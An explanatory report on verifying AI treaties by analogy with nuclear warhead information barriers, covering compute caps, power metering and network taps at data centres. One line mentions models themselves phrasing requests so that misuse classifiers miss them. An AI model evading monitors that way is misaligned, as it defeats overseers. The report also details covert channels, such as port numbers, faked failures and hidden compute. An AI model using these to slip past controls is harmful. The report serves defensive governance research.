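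Norway and the United Kingdom set up their barrier project partly to study this problem. Reistad writes in *Disarmament Verification* that the project's purpose was to understand how to build and maintain joint confidence in equipment. The two teams designed the hardware and software together and planned for authentication from the start.

In December 2011, four years into the partnership, officials and specialists from twelve countries without nuclear weapons attended a workshop on it. The UK-Norway Initiative's report on the workshop records widespread agreement that equipment both sides could trust still needed major technological development. Some obstacles were not technical. Participants could not say how much confidence would be enough, and according to the report, inspectors with limited access can never have complete confidence. The report suggests building confidence in layers.

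The partners had also found that a helpful host made inspectors more confident. This is useful for running an inspection, but it is a weak reason to trust a machine, since a host that intends to cheat can be helpful too. In 2014 and 2015 the partners worked with King's College London to study how inspectors' trust develops, using students in mock inspections.

A 1958 agreement allows Britain and the United States to exchange classified information about nuclear weapons. This gave them an unusual advantage, because they could try their methods on real warheads without a security breach if a barrier failed. In 2009 their specialists met at Sandia to discuss authentication and concluded that several of the available technologies were less useful than they had expected. At a second meeting, in 2014, they put more emphasis on joint development, which they were already using for a radiation monitor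 that would satisfy both host and inspector. Allies who can share secrets are good at finding technical faults, but they are less likely to learn how a real adversary would react to those faults.

### Old processors and hidden changes

A modern processor contains billions of transistors, too many for an inspector to check one by one. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) therefore describes a radiation detection system built around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in many early home computers. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, and they are large enough to trace under an ordinary microscope.

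The chip's age also makes it very unlikely that its makers built in a back door for measuring warheads, since they could not have expected it to be used that way. The Princeton system keeps its sensitive information only on punched cards, which also let anyone see where the data are and destroy them.

Using an old chip protects better against sabotage by its original designers than against later sabotage. A state could make a new chip, put it in an old-looking package and slip it into the supply. Taking apart a sample of the chips would help, but it would not prove that the chip in use is genuine. An old chip is also too slow to keep up with the data moving through an AI data centre, though it can compare the short radiation fingerprints that warhead inspections require.

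A chip could still be altered without the inspector detecting it. The most thorough way to examine a chip is to strip it down layer by layer, which destroys it, so the inspector can only do this to other copies and has to assume that the working chip is the same. Some changes are also hard to see, because a manufacturer can alter how a transistor behaves by changing the impurities in the silicon, without changing the visible layout of the circuit.

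Testing cannot rule out tampering. A rigged processor could work normally until it encounters one particular 64-bit number. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ such numbers, and a laboratory that tried a billion every second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. Some proposals for AI monitoring avoid this problem by not requiring the two sides to trust the same chip.

Specialists have no accepted method for proving that an electronic system is free of vulnerabilities. This claim rests on a series of judgements by people who build such systems, not on a proof that no method could exist. The 2011 workshop reached its conclusion about jointly trusted equipment after hearing how Norway and Britain had built theirs. Eight years later, Kütt and Glaser still found no viable warhead system. *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, by Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, explains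 part of the difficulty. Designers have followed rules of thumb, such as keeping the machine simple and putting few components on the secret side. The Sandia team knew of no theory that would let designers go beyond these rules, and a machine may satisfy all of them and still have a weakness that nobody thought to look for.

### Never recording the secret

If nobody can fully trust a machine with a secret, one option is to build a machine that never holds the secret. Glaser and colleagues introduced their version in 2012 with an example. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in each bucket. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining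 pair, and Bob counts the marbles in those two buckets.

If the totals match, the bags match, but Bob cannot work out what was in them because he does not know how many marbles were in the buckets beforehand. Alice could try to hide a difference between the bags by preparing one uneven pair of buckets, but she would have only a one-in-ten chance that Bob left that pair until last. Randomly selecting equipment protects against cheating in the same way.

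In a 2014 *Nature* paper, the three researchers adapted this to neutron images of warheads. A neutron source sits on one side of the container and an array of detectors on the other, and the number of neutrons reaching each detector depends on what is between them. The proposed detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into lasting bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they can record the result without electronics.

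Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review of the scheme by a panel at Sandia, set out how it would work. The two sides agree on a total for every detector. The host then secretly preloads each detector with the complement of the count that it expects from a genuine warhead, which is the agreed total minus that count. In this invented example the agreed total is 10,000, and the dummy contains too little plutonium:

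| Detector | Genuine count (secret) | Preload (secret) | Total for a genuine item | Dummy's count | Total for the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 5,200 | 4,800 | 10,000 | 5,200 | 10,000 |
| Halfway | 3,400 | 6,600 | 10,000 | 4,100 | 10,700 |
| Centre | 1,800 | 8,200 | 10,000 | 2,900 | 11,100 |

Every genuine item of this type gives a flat image, with a neutron count of about 10,000 everywhere. Counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the total, or 100 here, so the inspector should expect readings within a few hundred of 10,000. The dummy's central reading is 11 standard deviations too high.

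Chance variation can also leak information. If the preload were exactly 8,200 each time, only the 1,800 neutrons from the measurement would vary, by about 42. At the edge, the 5,200 measured neutrons would vary by about 72. Someone who saw many results could work backwards from the difference. The host therefore has to vary the preloads at random, so that every total varies by about 100.

The inspector also needs protection against a host that preloads the detectors so that a dummy passes. The host presents several items and several preloaded arrays, and the inspector decides at the last minute which array to use with which item. If one item is genuine and the other is a dummy with an array preloaded to match it, the host has a 50% chance of escaping detection. The chance of escaping detection in five independent rounds is about 3%. Marleau and colleagues thought this late choice was one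 of the scheme's best features, because the inspector gains confidence even though the host keeps the detectors and the data.

The panel was less convinced that the scheme was a zero-knowledge proof. Cryptographers can repeat a challenge as often as they like, but each of these measurements might take from tens of minutes to several hours, so more than a few dozen per item would be impractical. The scheme also proves only that the items are alike, so a host could pass every time by presenting identical empty containers. The inspector therefore needs a trusted reference warhead at each inspection, whereas a system such as TRIS needs only a stored measurement of one.

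A failed test is more dangerous to the host than a successful one. Suppose the inspector asks to see the equipment reject an empty container, and knows that 6,000 neutrons would pass through it to the halfway detector. If the detector shows 12,600, the inspector can subtract 6,000 to get the preload of 6,600, then subtract that from 10,000 to get the secret count of 3,400. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors would show the preloads directly. Even a container slightly out of position would leave faint outlines in the image, and the panel warned that these could build up over many apparently successful measurements.

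Marleau and colleagues suggest mixing the detectors in a box before anyone reads them, so that the inspector sees the readings without knowing where each came from. They were not sure this would be enough, since the spread of the readings might still reveal something. The host could instead check each result before showing it, but letting the host withhold results would remove much of what the inspector gained by choosing.

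In early computer simulations, Glaser and colleagues could distinguish a simplified plutonium component from one with 800 g of plutonium removed, one made of plutonium dioxide and one made of lead. *Zero-Knowledge Protocol Imaging for Future Arms Control Treaties* (Gilbert, Fiedler and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to pursue such images: future treaties may require inspectors to determine a warhead's type, which would take more intrusive measurements than past treaties used.

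The idea is hard to transfer to a data centre. Radiation from a warhead can pass through a room without anyone recording it, but models, code and messages are stored as readable data before the inspector arrives.

### Comparing two warheads at once

The preloaded detectors are harder to authenticate because they contain the secret before the measurement begins. In Sandia's *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report*, Marleau (2025) argues that Princeton has turned the information barrier into a physical one rather than removing it, since the inspector cannot examine the loaded equipment. Marleau makes the same criticism of a Massachusetts Institute of Technology system that hides a measured spectrum with metal foils of secret thicknesses.

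Sandia's alternative, an imager called CONFIDANTE, compares two items directly and needs no preload. A single neutron detector sits in the middle of a rotating mask, with one item on each side. The two halves of the mask have inverse patterns, so wherever the mask is open towards the first item, it is closed towards the same part of the second.

With the simplest mask, a half-cylinder, two identical items might each contribute, for example, 600 neutrons a minute when the mask is open towards them and 100 when it blocks them. The detector then counts 700 in either position. If the second item is weaker and contributes 480 and 80, the count changes from 680 when the mask is open to the first item to 580 when it is open to the second, which shows that the items differ. A finer pattern also compares the items' shapes, because when a part is missing from one item, nothing balances the signal from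 the matching part in the other.

Sandia first tested the imager at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on hemispheres of plutonium oxide. It confirmed matching arrangements and rejected different ones. The inspector still needs one trusted warhead, but it does not have to come first. If every item has matched the next in a chain of comparisons, a later match with a trusted warhead would authenticate them all.

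In the procedure Marleau describes for a real inspection, both sides open the machine and look at the detector, motor and electronics. They test it with a neutron source kept in joint custody, at a distance and mask position that the inspectors choose. The hosts then line up the two items and set the mask, and the inspectors start the count. When it ends, they check whether either of two alarms has gone off, one for too many neutrons and one for too few. The hosts then turn the mask to a new position, and the process repeats.

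Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, used very simple electronics. Apart from the motor control, which they assumed the host would run, they needed only two threshold alarms and an analogue circuit to pick out the neutrons. But the inspectors see only the alarms, not the counts. CONFIDANTE's original attraction was that inspectors could watch the data as they came in, so this brings back a small information barrier, probably because the cancellation is imperfect. Slight misalignment can reveal outlines, and Marleau warns that fluctuations as the edges of the mask pass the detector could reveal design information if someone saved the data from many measurements.

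The alarm settings are also a compromise, since wider settings reduce the risk of accusing an honest host but let through larger differences between the items. If the inspectors set the alarms three standard deviations from the expected count, a matching pair has about a 0.3% chance of triggering one at each mask position, or about a 5% chance of triggering at least one over twenty positions. At two standard deviations, the chance over twenty positions rises to about 60%.

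In the laboratory trials, Sandia used two radiation sources of equal strength and moved each in a circle, so that on average it resembled a ring. Matching pairs of rings had radii of 5, 10 or 15 cm. In the pairs that should fail, one ring was 2 cm larger than the other. The final account, *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, *Science & Global Security*, December 2025), covers twenty trials. The alarm rates agreed with the model's predictions within the uncertainties, and the team judged them "large enough to encourage treaty compliance".

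That is a claim about deterrence, since a host may decide not to cheat because an alarm is fairly likely, even though it is far from certain. Twenty trials are also too few to establish a low error rate. Even with no errors in twenty trials, the true error rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The rings are a useful test of the principle, but they are much simpler than a warhead in its container.

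Marleau's team has also designed a gamma-ray version, COGNIZANT, to be more portable. They wanted a mask under 50 kg and a measurement of an hour or less. These aims conflict because a smaller mask needs a smaller detector to keep the same detail, and a smaller detector takes longer to collect enough radiation.

### Research without a treaty

Governments have paid for decades of this work without agreeing to use any of it, so critics can say that verification research is only a show of disarmament. A nuclear power can hold exercises, publish reports and invite foreign visitors while keeping all its warheads. The governments' own descriptions of the work lend this criticism some support. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits its members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. NNSA presents the British-American programme as expressing that commitment, and one aim of the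 2011 workshop was to show that countries could contribute to their Article VI obligations through research.

The reply is that the equipment has to exist before negotiations begin. Marleau says in R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017) that there is little time for research once a treaty is under discussion, and that governments may be more willing to negotiate if technical solutions are available. NNSA found that the methods take a long time to develop, partly because weapons plants have strict safety and security rules.

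This is a good argument for starting early, but it does not address the concern that a government may be content to keep researching indefinitely. The AVNG partly supports both views. It was ready years too late for the Trilateral Initiative, but having it in 2002 might not have saved the programme, which had lost its political backing.

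## Choosing a question about computing that has a yes-or-no answer

A warhead barrier compares a measurement with an agreed threshold or a stored reference. A barrier at a data centre would have to do the same, but a treaty on AI is likely to start from an aim such as preventing dangerous capabilities, which no instrument can measure. Negotiators would have to turn the aim into a technical rule, choose something measurable that shows whether an operator has kept the rule, and agree what to compare it with. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, warns that the rule can fail to achieve the aim even when an operator keeps it. An operator might prove that it trained a model with fewer operations than the treaty allows, and the model might still be dangerous.

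The table lists four questions a barrier might answer, from least to most intrusive. "Serving" a model, which specialists call inference, means running a finished model to answer users.

| Question | What the barrier must measure | Secrets the measurement touches | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a training run below a compute cap? | The number of operations in the run | The size of the run and how efficiently the operator uses its chips | Firm far from the cap, weak close to it |
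| Was the cluster training a model or only serving one? | Patterns in power, memory use and network traffic | The operator's workloads and schedule | Weak if the operator disguises the work |
| Did the cluster run only an approved model? | Whether recorded answers match that model's | Model weights and a sample of users' requests | Close to exact for the records checked |
| Did anyone put the model to a prohibited use? | The meaning of requests and answers | Whatever users write and receive | A judgement that can be wrong either way |

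### Counting operations against a cap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty with a rule of the first kind. The treaty is meant to postpone AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

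A compute cap works like an attribute, because the verifier learns that a run was below 10²⁴ operations but not how far below. The measurements behind that verdict reveal much more. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, expects a monitor to ask for chip inventories, the connections between chips, their utilisation, the network traffic and details of the training work. The monitor could learn from these how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work on national security.

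The total number of operations is

chips × maximum operations per second × utilisation × seconds

where utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum speed that the run actually achieves. The following figures are illustrative. A thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation. They perform about 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the cap. At 38% they perform about 0.98 × 10²⁴, which is under it. Two percentage points of utilisation decide the verdict.

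An inspector can count the chips and look up their maximum speed, but cannot see utilisation from outside. Utilisation depends on the software, how the chips share the work and how long they wait for data. The RAND paper lists estimating the best utilisation a given workload could achieve as an open research problem. The result also depends on the run's dates. At 40% utilisation, the run would have passed if it had ended about 26 hours earlier.

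The treaty would also have to define an operation. Training software sometimes repeats a calculation to save memory, and the rule could either count the repeat or exclude it. The count also depends on the number format. An Nvidia A100, an AI chip introduced in 2020, can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit integers, so the total for a month's work on the same chip could double with the format.

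Errors in estimating a run's computing matter little when the run is far from the cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. A verifier whose estimates could be off by 20% could still easily tell that both runs exceeded the cap. For runs close to the cap, the parties could agree on a margin, for example by treating only estimates above 1.2 × 10²⁴ as violations. This would protect honest operators from false alarms but effectively raise the cap for dishonest ones.

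Engineers can work out how large the errors are, but governments have to decide how much error to accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept, not a result from seismology.

### What a power meter can establish

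One way to estimate the total without reading anything inside the computers is to measure their electricity. Every operation uses some energy, and the verifier could install and guard a meter outside the machines. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how much undeclared work such a meter could miss. (Baker is the researcher who compared nuclear and AI verification in 2023.)

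They ran their main experiments on a single A100 and read its energy use from a counter built into the chip, as a stand-in for an external meter. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold, mainly with the number format but also with the data. Even for 16-bit arithmetic alone, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A verifier who sees only the total energy has to accept any energy per operation in that range. An operator whose declared work is at the low end could therefore use the difference for undeclared work.

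Kimpson and colleagues express the most that could be hidden as a share of what the chip could have done if it had spent the whole period on work in the declared format. This share cannot exceed the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = h × (r₁ − r₂) / r₃ + b

capacity limit = (1 − h) × g

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₂ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and r₃ is the lowest energy per hidden operation. b allows for uncertainty about the power the chip draws when it is not computing, and g is how many times faster the hidden work can run than the declared work. More declared work makes hidden work harder to detect but leaves less time on the chip for it.

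The worst case is at h = 0.42, where the energy limit is 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16 and the capacity limit is 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. The meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden operations may use a faster format.

This is an upper limit that an operator might not be able to reach. In practical tests on a second A100, the team hid work equal to 41% of capacity, and the GPU used the same energy as in a run with no hidden work.

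The bound falls if the verifier knows more. It drops to 0.34 if the verifier can rerun the declared work on its own hardware, measure the resources that work uses, and observe the chip's clock speed. No method for observing clock speed is ready to use, and without that observation the bound stays at about 1. If the hidden work must also use at least as many resources as the transformer computations the team measured (transformers are the design behind most language models), the bound is 0.071. Also assuming that the chip was never cold and idle lowers it to 0.059.

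Even that last figure is too large for the example above, because it equals almost six points of utilisation and a difference of two points decided the verdict there. On the thousand-chip cluster, hidden work equal to 41% of capacity would come to about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the entire cap. These comparisons apply a result for one chip to a whole cluster, which Kimpson and colleagues do not attempt. They expect a real external meter to do worse, because it would also record cooling and losses in power conversion. A meter could still reveal a large discrepancy but could not settle a close case.

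The study also assumes that the declared work really ran, since a meter cannot confirm this. It covers only the amount of computing, not the kind.

### Telling training from serving

Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, chip monitoring would begin by checking what kind of computing a cluster is doing. Operators could keep serving existing models, so the verifier would want to know that a cluster serving them was not also training a new one. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations for days or weeks, which can leave a regular pattern in the power record, while power use during serving tends to follow users' demand.

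Software can look for such patterns. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model read records of a cluster's power, memory use, clock speed and temperature. It judged whether the cluster was training or serving, and also classified the size of the model the cluster was running. These records would have to stay behind a barrier because they can reveal information, such as model size, that the treaty does not call for.

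Kimpson and colleagues note that existing classifiers lose accuracy when someone disguises the work. Training and serving also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common way to improve a model, the model produces many answers and the training software adjusts it according to how good they are. Much of that work looks like serving, so a treaty would have to define which category it belongs to before any classifier could give a meaningful yes or no.

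### An approved model as a template

A list of approved models works much like a set of templates. The operator would submit a model for approval and give the verifier a commitment to its weights. Later, the barrier would rerun a random sample of recorded requests with the committed weights and check whether the answers matched the recorded ones.

This comparison could be much more exact than the one for warheads. TRIS, the Sandia system, had to tolerate small differences between genuine warheads of the same type, whereas two copies of a model are either identical or different. Rerunning a request can still give a slightly different answer, because rounding depends on the order of the calculations. Cankaya argues that the results will match exactly if the operator records the chip type, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and the number of requests they processed together.

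The verifier does not need to check every record. According to Cankaya's statistics, if 1,000 randomly chosen records all match, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of all records are false. But at a site that handles a million requests a day, 0.3% is 3,000 requests a day.

The initialisation problem, how to trust the reference item, takes a different form with models. The commitment fixes exactly which model the authorities examined, so the difficulty is knowing whether they were right to approve it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, prefers a list of approved models to a list of banned ones because it is hard to show that an unknown model lacks a given ability. But the methods for showing that an approved model lacks it, such as testing the model or training it to refuse certain tasks, are not robust either.

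An approved list also needs constant upkeep. Any retraining changes the weights, so even a minor update would need a new entry. Cankaya would also list the surrounding software, since the same model can do much more when a program gives it tools and lets it work through a long task.

### Judging what a model was used for

Cankaya considers the prohibited use of an approved model the hardest violation to detect. His examples of uses that might be banned include covert influence campaigns, fraud, and helping unapproved users with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear work. To detect any of these, the barrier has to process users' prompts and the model's answers, then judge the users' intent. Intent is hard to judge because a student and a poisoner may ask almost the same chemistry question.

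AI companies already screen their own services for misuse. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add another prohibited subject to these systems but much harder to prove to outsiders that the screening covers everything. Users, or the models themselves, may phrase a request so that the classifier labels it harmless. Anthropic's Clio system analyses how customers use its models and gives staff only general summaries. According to Cankaya, the company deliberately does not connect Clio's output to automatic enforcement. If a company is this cautious about acting against its own customers, a government should hesitate to accuse another country on similar evidence.

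The number of requests makes a simple pass or fail difficult. Suppose the barrier screens a million requests a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000. It will raise about 100 false alarms daily, so a site that must have no flags will fail every day. The parties could instead allow a certain number of flags, but a violator could then stay within that limit. A system called Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and reports on them, can answer "true", "false" or "unsure", or report an error. Allowing "unsure" reflects the evidence more accurately, but someone then has to decide what to do about that answer.

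The third and fourth questions are connected. If the authorities could establish that an approved model could not help with a prohibited task, nobody would need to screen users' messages for that task. They cannot yet do this reliably, so there will be pressure to ask the more intrusive question. Governments that want to protect users' privacy therefore have a reason to invest in better testing before approval.

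### Whether a total says enough

Cankaya and Daley disagree about how much a verifier can learn from the less intrusive questions. Cankaya, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asserts that totals, such as the operations in a training run or the split between training and serving, are not enough to guard against covert AI development or deployment. He wants evidence that can identify every pass of data through a model. His paper is a working draft, and he asks readers whether this attempts too much.

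Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that governments could verify training compute in the near term. A large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and it can produce evidence before the model is finished. But he says training compute is not "a permanent proxy", partly because a model can gain abilities without new training by doing more computing each time someone uses it.

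Better methods also weaken the proxy. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in about 18 months a developer could achieve with 10²⁴ operations what now takes 5 × 10²⁴. Their agreement therefore also restricts research into better methods and lets the parties revise the cap, whereas a plutonium threshold does not need this kind of revision.

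Daley and Cankaya disagree partly because they have different rules in mind. Daley's example is an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. The agreement is meant to give warning, so the verifier needs to know the size of a run. Cankaya's examples include rules about how models reason and what people do with them, and a verifier can learn almost nothing about those from the total amount of computing.

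He has a stronger point about evidence. The power study suggests that coarse measurements cannot establish even a total when an operator is determined to hide work. But the verdict can be less detailed than the evidence. A barrier could examine detailed records inside the site and report only whether a run was below the cap. It would then need records as sensitive as Cankaya's to produce a verdict as limited as Daley's proposal requires.

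### Declared use and hidden sites

All four questions assume that the verifier knows where the computers are. The RAND paper divides verification into checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that there is no undeclared computing. For declared computing, the verifier has to confirm that the operator did what it declared, and then that this was allowed. Undeclared computing could take place on a cluster the verifier knows about or at a site it doesn't know about.

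A barrier is designed for the first task, comparing an operator's declaration with records from the site and testing those records against the rule. It can also help with undeclared work on a known cluster if the verifier can account for everything the chips had time to do, which is the purpose of the power measurements. It cannot help with a secret site, because nobody has installed a barrier there. A warhead barrier likewise cannot detect a warhead that the host never brings to the inspection.

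Verifiers would have to find hidden sites by other means, such as satellites, sales records, whistleblowers and spies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and may miss smaller ones. The chips in the worked example are about as fast as an H100, so a thousand of them would draw roughly 1 megawatt. A cluster able to break the proposed cap in a month could therefore be too small for satellites to find reliably.

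Records of ownership would help, but they are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large facilities. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to search for chips that already exist.

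Scher and colleagues would also ban keeping more than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site. At 40% utilisation, sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the limit substantially protects the main cap. But they would reach 10²², where the draft begins to require approval, in about 18 days. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on AI research, because researchers can test many new ideas on very few chips.

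The RAND paper points out that a government planning to cheat will choose the route least likely to get it caught. If that route is a secret site, reading more of what users write at declared sites will do little to stop the cheating.

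## Building the barrier around a data centre

At a declared site, a barrier needs records of the computing that nobody can rewrite later, and a place to examine them without showing them to the verifier. Cankaya's working draft, published in June 2026, combines the two in one design. Nuclear engineers never found a way to convince two governments that the same chip has no hidden functions. This design avoids that problem by having each side use computers it trusts. The parts that both sides must trust are simple optical ones, such as fused glass fibres, which either side can examine under a microscope.

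*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the equipment at the edge of the site, builds on earlier work. The RAND paper described a layer of network taps, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues for an Oxford research group, introduced "digital perimeters" that commit to a cluster's traffic.

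The working draft assumes the hardest case, in which a government and all its companies work together to break the agreement, while the verifier's government and companies work together to steal their secrets. Neither side wants to be caught, however, so an imperfect system can still make cheating not worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm from exposure, is greater than the expected gain.

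### Following one request

Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a contract, and the model writes a summary of 70 tokens (word fragments). The request and the summary both cross the only network link to a group of a few hundred AI chips. The same link carries other users' messages, file transfers and the operator's commands.

An optical splitter sends a copy of the light to the verifier's network tap. The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and computes a commitment to each group. Its circuits are fixed, so nobody can reprogram it. It does not interpret the contents, so it handles the summary as part of a stream of bytes. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each commitment covers 150 packets with one token in each. If another user's answer of 120 tokens goes out just before the summary, one commitment covers that answer and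 the first 30 tokens of the summary, and the next covers the remaining 40.

The groups have to be fairly large, or the verifier could guess what is in them. A model's vocabulary may contain about 200,000 tokens, so that many guesses would be enough to uncover a single token in a standard wrapper. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip, computing hashes for a month, could uncover a group of up to about seven tokens of ordinary text, so a group of 150 would be far too large to guess.

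The commitments travel to the verifier through the operator's forwarding equipment. The equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes any message the tap might have hidden in the light. It can also release the commitments in batches or at random intervals to remove any message hidden in their timing. Splitters on the fibre let each side check the other. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent nothing else, while the verifier's equipment compares what it sent with what the operator forwarded. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a message. Instead, both sides record when each commitment arrives.

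The operator keeps the plain records, or enough information to recreate them exactly. It also writes a manifest listing what it claims each stretch of traffic contained. The verifier holds only the hashes, though the host government may well be able to demand the records from an operator on its territory.

Some weeks later, the verifier picks the commitment that covers the start of the summary. The challenge enters an evaluation enclosure inside the data centre over a link that carries light in only one direction. The operator must supply all the traffic that commitment covers, along with the model's weights and the technical details needed to run it again. Because the commitment also covers the other user's answer, a single check brings two people's correspondence into the enclosure.

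The enclosure contains at least three small clusters of computers, with different suppliers, hardware and software. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier trusts another, and the last belongs to a third party. Each cluster receives the same inputs and does the same work:

1. It rebuilds the requests and answers from the packets and checks them against the manifest and the hash.
2. It reruns the requests on the declared model and compares the answers.
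3. It screens the work against the rules, for example by checking that the model is on the approved list.
4. It compares its verdict with those of the other clusters.

A verdict leaves the enclosure only if the clusters agree, and both sides then receive a copy. A pass can contain only the challenged hashes, while a fail can also contain the hashes of the suspicious records. If a record is missing or does not match its hash, the operator fails the check outright. If a rerun gives a different answer or the clusters disagree, an investigation follows, because a fault could have caused either.

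A computer simple enough for one side to trust fully is too slow to run a large model. Cankaya therefore proposes that it pass the heavy calculation to ordinary AI chips that nobody trusts. The trusted computer sends those chips the request but not the answer that the operator recorded. A rigged chip cannot copy an answer it has not received, so the practical way to match the recorded answer is to do the calculation correctly.

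### The nuclear counterpart of each step

Cankaya cites CIVET and TRIS as precedents for the enclosure. The other comparisons in this table are looser.

| Step at the data centre | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|
| A splitter copies the traffic | Radiation passes through the closed container to a detector |
| The tap computes commitments | TRIS signs a template, so that nobody can swap it later |
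| The operator recomputes the hashes | The British-Norwegian host reads the inspectors' notes before they leave |
| The operator keeps the plain records | The host keeps CIVET's template card |
| The verifier picks records after the event | The inspector decides at the last minute which Princeton detector array to use with which item |
| The enclosure examines the records | CIVET or TRIS processes the measurement |
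| Independent computers must agree | CIVET halts if its program does not match the inspecting side's check data |
| The enclosure releases a verdict | The inspector sees "go" or "no-go" |

One large difference is that the British-Norwegian barrier deleted its measurement immediately, whereas a data centre operator has to keep its records for as long as the verifier may ask about them. Keeping them requires a large store of private material, but it also lets the verifier examine old records with better software, so an operator trying to cheat would have to anticipate methods that nobody has invented yet.

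The enclosure is also far more complicated than its predecessors. It has to run whole AI models and any screening programs the parties add later, so neither side could inspect it as thoroughly as they could inspect CIVET. Cankaya relies on independent copies instead. This works only if the copies don't share a weakness, and three machines from different suppliers may still use some of the same code.

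### Getting results past the tap

The taps are meant to stop the results of a forbidden computation from leaving the site unnoticed. They do not prevent the computation itself, but the reasoning is that a secretly trained model is of little use if it can never leave the building or answer anyone outside. The operator will therefore look for ways to hide information in traffic that seems ordinary.

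Network software makes many arbitrary choices, and each can carry a message. For instance, every connection has a port number, which helps computers sort their traffic. Someone who picks 5000 to mean "no" and 5001 to mean "yes" sends one bit per connection. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a thousand connections a second would carry about 10 megabytes a day this way.

They would put a device called an active warden on the link to overwrite such choices with random values. If either side could pick the values, it could use them to send messages of its own, so each side commits to a secret number before either reveals one, and the warden uses a combination of the two. The warden also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information in their timing.

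An operator could also send out information by pretending that a machine had failed. If answers can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the point where one breaks off can convey about 13 bits. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) might have 96 real failures a day, so faking that many would send about 1,000 bits a day. That is far too little to copy a model but enough to send a password or a short instruction.

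Radio waves, sound and power cables could bypass the link. Cankaya thinks reducing these channels to less than a few kilobits a second is much more achievable than closing them completely, and suggests jamming, shielding and filters on the power lines. At one kilobit a second, a terabyte model would take more than 250 years to leak, while a page of text would take less than half a minute. A leak at that rate could therefore be harmless under a rule against secret training but serious under a rule about what people ask a model to do.

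The enclosure needs much stricter protection, because it contains verifier-controlled computers that handle weights and users' messages. Cankaya warns that even a few bits escaping could matter. The enclosure may fill only three racks, which would make it far easier to guard than the rest of the data centre.

Cankaya also suggests an optional check on the machines' memory. The verifier fills it with random data, then requests randomly chosen parts under a time limit. If a machine returns them correctly and in time, it has no room left for an undeclared model. Filling the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling its storage drives would take hours. The check resembles the sweeps of supposedly empty containers in the British-Norwegian exercise.

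### Why a rerun has to match exactly

Rounding can make a rerun give a different result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model does billions of additions for each token, and different chips and programs group them differently. The resulting tiny differences can sometimes change which word the model produces.

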